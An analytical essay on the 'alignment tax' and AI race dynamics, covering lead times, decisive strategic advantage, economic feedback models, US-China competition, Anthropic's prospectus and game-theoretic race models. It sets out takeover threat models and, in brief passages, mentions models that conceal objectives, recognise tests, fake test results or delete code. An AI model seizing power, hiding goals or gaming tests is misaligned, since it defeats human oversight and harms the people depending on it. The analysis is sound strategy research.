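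In his Arbital essay, Christiano considers a much faster race, in which AI goes from attracting little interest to far exceeding human ability within days or weeks. The first developer might then take over the world before anyone caught up. He suggests that this developer could accept AI that is a tenth as efficient and takes ten weeks to do this instead of one. By the formula, that 90% tax requires a lead of nine weeks. The required lead would be 99 weeks at 1% efficiency and about 1,900 years at 0.001%.

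Christiano therefore thought that people who expect such a fast race should care most about raising the efficiency of aligned AI from 0.001% to 10%. He did not think the scenario was likely, and he noted that the plan fails if competitors are close behind. Yudkowsky guessed that a careful project would need three years where a reckless one needed two, which implies that the careful project must start a year ahead.

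### Decisive strategic advantage

The formula shows when an aligned developer can finish first, but finishing first protects people only if rivals can't overtake that developer afterwards. The strongest protection would be a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A developer with this advantage could keep using an inefficient system indefinitely, because no rival could take anything from it.

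The usual argument that a small lead could produce such an advantage starts with an AI that can do AI research. The AI builds a better version of itself, which does the research faster and builds a still better version. A project that starts this process a few weeks before anyone else might soon have a system that no rival could resist. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists military uses such as advanced drone swarms, new forms of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyber weapons.

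Kokotajlo hoped that a project with this power and aligned AI would help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects rather than rule the world. He feared that an unaligned AI in the leading project would use the same power to take over.

### Whether a gradual takeoff allows it

Many people doubt that one project could get so far ahead. Christiano expected a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread among many competitors. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that forecast but saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

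Kokotajlo argued from history that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a handful of industrial powers divided up much of the world with little to stop them except each other. If technology advanced 10 times faster, the equivalent lead would be three years, and at 100 times faster it would be about four months.

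In his model, a project can build up this lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use public discoveries, so the one that keeps the most discoveries to itself has the most to use in total. It would have to keep its secrets, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. It would also have to survive without selling its best technology, but he pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

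His estimate of what a six-month lead is worth looks too high. He imagined a project whose lead shrinks to six months, and equated this with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he considered decisive.

Christiano objected that hoarding discoveries would slow a project down, because a company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on chips and further research, while one that hoards it becomes relatively poorer. He added that a company with much better technology than everyone else's could come to dominate the economy by selling products. Kokotajlo replied that hoarding would hold a project back only in the long run, since investors can support it for years. Kokotajlo also doubted that any company could take over the world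 through sales, because governments would tax or nationalise it, or others would copy it.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about countries. Christiano thought a major power might well pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones, and imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it.

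*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* then describes a more serious flaw that Kokotajlo found in his own argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has a three-year lead because it is 30 ideas ahead in a field that produces 10 ideas a year. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year and most of them are public, the same 30 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. Keeping a three-year lead through that acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

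He concluded that his original argument was wrong, but still thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

A general acceleration does less harm to a leader's ability to bear the alignment tax, because it shortens *T* as well as *L*. A leader with a year of work left and a three-month lead can bear a tax of 20%. If everyone becomes ten times faster, it has about five weeks of work left and a nine-day lead, and can still bear 20%. But work that depends on human speed doesn't get shorter. Three months of testing by people would have used up the whole original lead, and would take ten times as long as the new one.

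### When an economic lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines whether one economy could turn an early lead in AI into lasting dominance. Under a decisive economic advantage, the leader's gains finance further gains until the follower can no longer restore the balance. This doesn't necessarily let the leader coerce the follower, which might still have nuclear weapons or allies.

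The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can replace people at any task. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, the hardware available to run it, and, in some versions, capital. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so zero means they are equal.

Gaps tend to fade as the follower copies and invests, but they also feed one another. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. The extra income pays for more hardware. If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the quality gap *x* and the usage gap *z* change each year, once the initial head start has ended, by

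change in *x* = −*ax* + *βz*

change in *z* = *ρx* − *bz*

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which the two gaps fade by themselves, *β* is how much quality improves with wider use, and *ρ* is how much use widens with better quality. When *a* and *b* are both positive, the lead fades if *ab* is greater than *βρ* and grows if *ab* is smaller.

Suppose both gaps would fade by 20% a year on their own. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the lead fades by about 10% a year. If both are 0.3, the lead eventually grows by about 10% a year, even though the follower copies as quickly as in the first case. If *a* is negative, better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, and in this version of the model the lead always grows.

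A hardware shortage slows the leader but does not guarantee that the follower catches up. The leader can spend its higher income on chips, use more AI, learn from the experience and earn still more. If investment is slow, the leader's advantage usually still grows, but later.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters, giving the leader a temporary head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead faded in about 21% of them. In about 51%, the leader reached at least a hundred times the follower's income within 20 years. In the other 28%, the gap tended to widen slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

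A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of simulations that reached a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. But the share in which the lead faded stayed close to 20%. Whether a lead lasted depended on the strength of the feedback, and the head start mainly affected the size of the gap.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not forecasts. The direct feedback from AI quality to further AI progress was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, so progress was self-reinforcing in about 62.5% of simulations by assumption. Those simulations account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations without self-reinforcing progress, only 82, or about 5%, reached that gap. The model is therefore evidence that an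 early lead would rarely become overwhelming within 20 years if AI progress does not reinforce itself.

Sytsma also assumes that alignment succeeds, and does not model an alignment tax. A simple extension adds a recurring tax on the leader's yearly improvement. Suppose that, without the tax, the leader's AI would improve by 20 log points a year and the quality gap would grow by 10% of its size. A 10% tax subtracts 2 points a year, so the lead grows only if it exceeds 20 points, which means the leader's AI must be about 22% better than the follower's. With a 50% tax, it would have to be about 2.7 times as good. A leader below the threshold would lose its lead, and the feedback would then favour its rival.

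### How long leads are now

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, estimated that the United States led China in AI by at least several months. In September, Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

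Performance comparisons suggest that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed for much of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3% in October. An expert quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) called the American lead "narrow and fragile".

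A 3% gap in performance is compatible with a six-month lead. When the best models get most of a test right, only a few points separate them, but the follower may need months to gain those points. Some of the sources also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, and *China Daily* belongs to the Chinese state.

With a year of work left, a six-month lead would cover a tax of 33%, and a nine-month lead would cover 43%. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted now, which would cover 50% to 67%.

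A single company can't rely on its country's lead, because it also has to beat its domestic rivals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, were almost level on Agents' Last Exam. If one company were a month ahead with a year of work left, a tax of 8% would erase its lead.

The lead of closed models over open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is harder to estimate. Chinese developers have released many strong open-weight models, so the six-month estimate is a rough guide to this lead too. But Anthropic reports that these developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, so open models may be further behind. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of betting on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Being first is worth little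 with customers who are satisfied with what models could do a year ago.

### How rivals catch up

A follower can save money and time by learning from the leader's work. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models to their developers' talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models.

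A developer can copy a model's abilities without copying its safety training. Anthropic cites tests by an American government centre in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse and don't show that DeepSeek had copied anyone, but a follower could similarly leave out alignment work. It would then avoid both the alignment tax and much of the cost of the original research.

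Theft could eliminate the lead even faster, because a rival that stole a finished model's parameters could run the model at once. A leader can prevent distillation by not releasing its model, but it then gives up the sales revenue that Christiano thought essential, and the model can still be stolen.

Chips are harder to copy than software. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. An advantage in computing power therefore probably lasts longer than one in methods, provided the leader doesn't sell its chips to its rivals.

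### What safety rules would cost the United States

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates how much safety rules would shrink America's AI lead over China. He considers rules like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers.

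Alexander puts the annual budgets of two non-profit testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work. If training its next model costs $25–75 billion, the tests add at most 0.1% to that cost. People at AI companies told him that extra complexity, staff and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for later rules, including outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

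He puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold. If training became 2% more expensive, American companies could afford about 2% less of it, and the advantage would fall, as he says, to about 9.8-fold (10/1.02). He also equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each equal percentage increase in computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2% would shorten it by three to six days.

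That conversion may overstate the lead that extra computing power gives, because the experts in 2026 saw a lead of only about six months. Copying probably explains some of the difference. If a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of only six months, the 2% amounts to a delay of less than two days.

The estimate is weaker on delay. If a government took a month to review each model before release, the United States would lose up to a month, however little the review cost. Alexander also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and ten such rules come into force. Training would then cost twice as much, and the advantage would fall to fivefold. By his conversion, the rules would set the country back four to seven months, about the whole lead the experts reported.

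He thinks chip exports matter far more. Citing projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, he writes that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to 10 times, and selling advanced chips to China would cut it to about twice. Safety rules might even lengthen the lead, since better security would make models harder to steal and tracking would make chips harder to smuggle.

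Alexander's estimate is convincing for the rules he considers, but it is weak evidence about the alignment tax. Publishing a policy and testing a finished model are much cheaper than building a system that reliably does what its users want. A 50% tax on American developers would also cut a tenfold advantage to fivefold. And because every large American developer would have to follow the rules, the estimate doesn't show whether one company could bear a cost that its domestic rivals avoided.

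He also assumes that the contest is mainly over who has the best model, though he acknowledges that China hopes to win by using slightly worse AI more widely, in factories, robots and drones. Safety rules aimed at the largest developers would hardly affect a contest over use, but a lead in models wouldn't help the United States much either if American businesses were slow to use them.

### Who gets the lead and how they use it

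A lead can make up for the time spent on alignment only if a careful developer has it, and careless developers are more likely to get it. Suppose two equally able developers would each take between 10 and 20 months to build a system, with every time in that range equally likely. If an alignment tax cuts one developer's speed by 20%, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to about 23%. If the tax cuts its speed by 50%, it has no chance.

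Careful developers may still get ahead, for instance because they attract better researchers or start with more money. But a lead protects a careless developer just as much. If a careless developer gained a decisive advantage with an unaligned system, a careful one a few months behind might never get to use its aligned system.

A careful leader may also be unwilling to use up its lead. If it accepted the largest tax the formula allows, it would finish level with its rival, and it can only guess how far behind the rival is. A leader that thinks it is three months ahead but might be only one month ahead should plan for a tax of 8% rather than 20%. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. A longer lead would ease that pressure, but a company could use the extra time to make its models more capable instead of safer.

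Companies may also care more about profit than about keeping the lead. Alexander accuses industry leaders of citing the race with China to avoid regulation while selling China the best American technology when that is profitable.

Trying to gain a decisive advantage can also make rivals more dangerous. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the American atomic bomb led the Soviet Union to build its own. If the United States openly raced for decisive power, China might start a similar project, and both might cut corners on safety. A government that expected to lose might even attack before it was too late to stop its rival. The essay draws on *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that these dangers follow from the same assumptions that make the race seem worth winning.

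Mateusz also doubts that a decisive advantage is achievable. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the governments it wanted. Modern states have not found a morally acceptable way to establish lasting contact with the people of North Sentinel Island, who have only Stone Age technology. Moral concerns would restrain an aligned system more than an unaligned one, because the aligned system's users care about the people it might harm. If neither side could gain a decisive advantage, a race might leave both in a standoff like the Cold War, but with more dangerous weapons.

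Sytsma's simulations suggest why a rival might act early. In one set, the follower restricted the leader's chips and ability to expand only once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases that would otherwise have reached one when AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12% when it was. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A government that believed these results would have reason to act while the leader was only slightly ahead, which would leave the leader less time to spend on alignment than the formula implies.

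Kokotajlo has since proposed ways to avoid such a race. In *AI 2040*, a plan he wrote with others and discussed in a Lawfare interview, the United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other and delay superintelligence.

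## How scale, customers and staff could favour aligned AI

An early developer has time to spend on alignment, and a large one can spread the cost of alignment over more sales. A developer can become the largest without having been first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT months before Anthropic offered a chatbot to the public, but Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp that put Anthropic ahead in business customers in April 2026.

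### Fixed and recurring costs

Suppose the research needed to align an AI system costs $1 billion, however many people use the system. That adds 10% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion on everything else, but only 1% to those of a developer that spends $100 billion. Measured by τ, the tax falls from about 9% to 1%.

Costs that recur with every use do not shrink this way. If checks on each answer add another 5%, the smaller developer's extra cost rises from 10% to 15% and the larger one's from 1% to 6%, and growth cannot bring either figure below 5%. Human review is the clearest example because twice as much text takes twice as long to read.

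Anthropic's recent growth shows how quickly a fixed cost can shrink as a share of revenue. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The filing gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. A hypothetical alignment team costing $500 million a year would have used 11% of revenue in 2025, but only about 1.5% if revenue continued at the rate of the first half of 2026.

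Spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 160% of revenue to 48% over the same period but rose in dollars, from about $7.3 billion in all of 2025 to $7.8 billion in half of 2026. A safety check that always adds 1% to computing would therefore have cost more in those six months than in all of 2025.

The fixed costs of alignment may also grow with the size of the developer. Leike expected more expensive models to justify larger alignment teams. A company that spends ten times as much as another probably also builds more capable systems, which may need new alignment methods.

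Larger size lowers costs for careless developers too, so it offsets the tax only if the aligned developer is the larger one. Suppose each doubling of output cuts the cost per unit by 10%. An aligned developer twice the size of its rival could match the rival's costs despite a recurring tax of 10%, and one ten times the size could do so despite a tax of about 30%. It would have to be more than ten trillion times as large to offset a 99% tax, like that of the sparse networks OpenAI trained.

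### Copies that share a goal

Advanced AI could make size much more valuable to producers than it is now. Dai (2019) argues this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Dai starts from the fact that many industries already favour large producers, because of fixed costs and because some products become more useful as more people use them.

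The difficulty of getting people to work together limits companies. In a summary of Dai's argument, Rohin Shah wrote that the costs of coordinating human employees grow faster than the company does. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to talk or might disagree, while a thousand form 499,500. Companies use managers and departments to avoid most of these links, but a department may then protect its own budget or hide its mistakes.

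Copies of one AI that all serve the same person would have no such private interests. Dai concludes that they could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company owns today. They could do this without precisely defined goals, as long as they all took direction from that person.

The argument depends on the copies sharing a goal, whatever it is. A million copies of an AI that wants only paperclips would cooperate just as well. Aligned systems therefore gain this advantage only over unaligned ones whose copies want different things. That could happen if each copy wants a high score for its own work, like the employee in Christiano's comparison who cares only about good reviews. Each copy then has reason to hide errors from the others and take credit for their work. An owner who aligned the copies would remove these incentives and also keep more of the output. Nobody knows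 which kind of unaligned AI developers are more likely to build.

Greater economies of scale also would not necessarily put one owner in charge. If many people had equally capable AI, they might all find that a single large system works best and still not gain control of one another. If one person came to direct much of the economy through loyal copies, those systems would be aligned with their user, but everyone else would depend on that user's intentions.

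### Whether rivals copy alignment too

Evan Hubinger has argued that aligned AI might rarely have to compete with unaligned AI. He expects organisations that follow the first developer of advanced AI to copy its approach almost exactly, because it has already worked. If the first system is aligned, the later ones probably will be too. But if the first developer's alignment method has a hidden flaw, every later system would share it.

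A reader objected that if the first developer paid for alignment that its system did not need for everyday work, the second would be tempted to copy everything else and save the money. Hubinger replied that anyone building an AI system will want it to be aligned, and that reusing a method with a track record is the easiest and least risky way to align it.

His reply is most convincing for fixed costs. Once the first developer has published a method, followers get the research almost free, so they save little by leaving the method out. If the method also requires extra computing or human review for every task, followers keep saving money for as long as they don't use it. The spread of RLHF fits this pattern, because RLHF made models more useful and each company paid for it mainly during training. Safety training that only makes a model refuse requests is easier to leave out, and DeepSeek's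 high rate of compliance with malicious requests shows that a developer can release a strong model without much of it.

Developers sometimes converge on a safety measure because their customers have the same complaint. Anthropic at first required business users of its strongest models to let it store their data to monitor for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes a replacement that monitors use without storing the data, very similar to one OpenAI had recently previewed. Safety measures that burden customers less, as these do, are the most likely to spread.

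### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to encourage such copying through a strategy he calls a "race to the top". A company adopts a good practice and wins customers, staff or public trust, and its rivals then adopt it to avoid looking irresponsible. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of interpretability research, which studies how networks reach their answers. It attracted researchers to Anthropic, and he told recruits to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. Other companies then built interpretability teams.

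Amodei accepted that this removed Anthropic's advantage, and said the company then had to think of something new. But if all developers take on the same burden, none of them falls behind because of it, so the strategy could succeed even if the first company benefits only briefly.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced its competitors' safety policies. In 2023 it published a policy that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. CA23, a pseudonymous critic, thinks Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and calls that plan deeply flawed, but still grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

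Policies and research teams are visible to outsiders and cost little for a company of that size. Customers have been less receptive to safeguards they notice. Axios reported in September that Anthropic had begun to relax some safeguards after customers complained about how often its newest models refused requests. Better classifiers account for part of that change, so the product did not necessarily become less safe.

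Growth has not made Anthropic more willing to bind itself. According to the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $4 billion and dropped it when it was worth $380 billion. The blogger does not claim that the growth caused the company to drop the commitment. But if size alone made safety easier to afford, the commitment should have become easier to keep as the company grew.

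Staff may be better than customers at judging how careful a company is, because they see how it trains and tests its models. Researchers who care about safety can choose a careful employer, even for less money. Employees of many different developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which shows that concern about safety is common in the industry. But they had not all moved to the most careful developer, so this concern has limits as a market force.

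Staff may lose influence as AI does more of the work, because a company that needs fewer people for each dollar of sales loses less when some of them leave in protest. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later, according to 虎嗅网's account of the filing.

### Managing risk as a way to get ahead

Companies that use AI might also profit from caution. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, expects accidents to become a normal part of life with advanced AI. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complicated, tightly connected systems, small failures will sometimes combine into large ones whatever precautions people take. Jackson argues that the benefit left after subtracting the losses from accidents is what counts in the long run. A country or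 company that adopts AI late but manages its risks well could overtake one that adopted it early.

Suppose one company adopts AI immediately. It gains 100 a year and loses 40 to accidents, so it keeps 60. A second company first spends two years on precautions, which also reduce its yearly gain to 90. This amounts to a 10% tax, but the company loses only 10 a year to accidents, so it keeps 80. Its total gains catch up with the first company's after eight years. If the first company lost only 25 a year to accidents, the second would take 32 years to catch up, and if the first lost 20 or less, the second would never catch up.

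Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, and he does not estimate which is closest to the truth. He does give some reason to think careful companies could stand out. In a 2026 survey of companies already using AI, the consultancy Deloitte found that only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Two things weaken the argument for aligned AI. Jackson writes that a lasting advantage depends less on how developers build models than on how people use them. A company with good backups and a quick way to shut down its agents could run an unaligned system and still recover from most accidents. These measures are an alternative to alignment for reducing losses, and may be cheaper. Accidents also spread from one company to another, so a careful company pays for some of the mistakes other companies make, and those companies avoid part of the cost.

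### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows how one AI developer describes safety to potential investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. On the prospectus's cover, the company describes this legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility".

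Later in its IPO filing, Anthropic describes the same commitment as a risk, warning that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company lists investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts among the possible results, but says it expects to keep speaking out.

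Neither passage is strong evidence of what safety is worth. Companies use the front of a prospectus to attract investors, and lawyers list in the risk section anything that might later lead to a lawsuit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect investors to reward that willingness.

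Its sales record is just as hard to interpret. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, which shows that a company known for caution can grow extremely fast. But they may have chosen it because its models write code well. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz lists several likely reasons, including the rule on storing data, unpopular models and a strong new model from OpenAI.

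Most customers can also leave easily. Around 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from charges based on use, so a customer who finds a cheaper model can send the next task to that model instead. The head of one technology company told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

Ordinary buyers can hardly reward the most careful AI developer if experts disagree sharply about whether a developer is careful. Anthropic's reputation for safety, for example, is disputed. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation behind *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), joined scientists, lawyers and technology leaders in a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

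### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for limiting how its AI could be used. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and later loosened its terms for national security work. It kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused.

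President Trump then said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March, Hegseth formally declared its Claude models a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove them within 180 days. Contractors cannot use them for Pentagon work either.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one, which leaves the Pentagon's exclusion of the company in place for now. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in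 late November that the full court probably would, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

The direct loss was small, because the contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, just after the ban. The indirect loss could be larger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute may lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, whoever wins in court.

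This cost came from Anthropic's usage policy. It counts as a cost of alignment only to the extent that the company would lift its ban on autonomous weapons once it trusted the model.

The appeals court's reasoning is relevant to alignment, though. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon wanted a system that followed its user's intentions and suspected that Claude would follow Anthropic's instead. Some buyers may therefore pay for AI that is aligned with them but consider the developer's own safeguards a defect.

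### What buyers can observe

Customers have good reasons to pay for reliable AI. Jackson cites agents that leaked sensitive information and others that wiped a company's code. Buyers notice failures like these quickly and can switch to another developer, so a developer that trains its agents not to delete files or fake test results should earn back some of the cost. Methods that prevent everyday misbehaviour may also prevent some dangerous misbehaviour.

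Rare failures are much harder for customers to punish. Suppose a company gives an AI system 100,000 tasks a year. If the system fails at one task in a hundred, the company sees a thousand failures a year. If it does something ruinous once in ten million tasks, the company has about a 1% chance of seeing that happen in a given year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, the company would need around 30 million tasks without a ruinous failure, which would take 300 years. A rival system with half as many ordinary failures and ten times as many ruinous ones would look like the better product.

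Even a long record of good behaviour would prove little if the system behaved well only in situations like those it had already faced. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) judges the expected harm from undetected misalignment of this kind to be low. But it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic's prospectus says that its models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Buyers have far less access to the models than Anthropic does.

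Even a buyer who knew the odds of an AI causing damage would pay too little for a safer one if the damage could exceed what the buyer owns. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on AI that has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, which would justify paying 10% more for a system without the risk. But if the company owns only $100 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year and it would pay only 1% more.

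Compulsory insurance could close that gap by making the company pay for the whole risk in advance. Insurers would have a reason to investigate which systems are safe and charge less for them. However, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover the losses from the largest accidents.

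## Why developers may refuse to pay alone

If customers and insurers do not cover the cost of alignment, developers have to pay some of it, and their willingness depends partly on whether their rivals pay too. In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

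### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both pay for alignment, or neither does, each can expect 50. If only one pays, that careful developer can expect 30 and the careless one 70. Each careless developer also independently adds a 10% chance of a disaster that would destroy the prize and inflict a further loss of *D* on each developer.

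If one developer is careless, the chance of avoiding disaster is 90%. The careless developer therefore expects 90% of 70, or 63, minus 0.1*D*. If both are careless, the chance falls to 81%. The table shows what a developer can expect in each case.

| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Expected result | *D* = 100 | *D* = 140 | *D* = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
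| Careless | Careful | 63 − 0.1*D* | 53 | 49 | 47 |
| Careful | Careless | 27 − 0.1*D* | 17 | 13 | 11 |
| Careless | Careless | 40.5 − 0.19*D* | 21.5 | 13.9 | 10.1 |

Against a careful rival, a developer does better by being careless if 63 − 0.1*D* is more than 50, which means *D* is below 130. Against a careless rival, it does better by being careless if 40.5 − 0.19*D* is more than 27 − 0.1*D*, which means *D* is below 150. The limit is higher partly because the careless rival may cause a disaster anyway, so the developer's own carelessness adds nine percentage points to the risk instead of ten.

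When *D* is below 130, a developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *D* is 100, each developer ends up with 21.5, when each could have had 50 if both had been careful. Promising to be careful would not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise, so they need enforcement, such as a fine. In this example, a fine of more than 4.5 that a careless developer is certain to pay would make care the better choice in every case.

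When *D* is between 130 and 150, each developer does best to be careful if its rival is, and not otherwise. Each therefore needs assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other will be careful. If *D* is 140, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that its rival will be. If *D* is 132, the chance must be at least 89%.

When *D* is above 150, each developer always does better by taking care, so the two don't need to coordinate. But *D* includes only the developers' own losses, and bankruptcy limits those no matter how much a disaster harms others.

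Making alignment less of a competitive disadvantage can remove the problem. If a careful developer facing a careless one could expect 46 instead of 30, being careful would always be the better choice, even if *D* were zero. The careless developer would gain only four points of the prize, too little to justify a 10% chance of losing all of it.

The same three cases appear in a more realistic race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone), but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. Faster safety research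 favours pacing, but a race remains possible even when that research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

### More rivals and more hostile ones

The best-known model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), allows any number of teams. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

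Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

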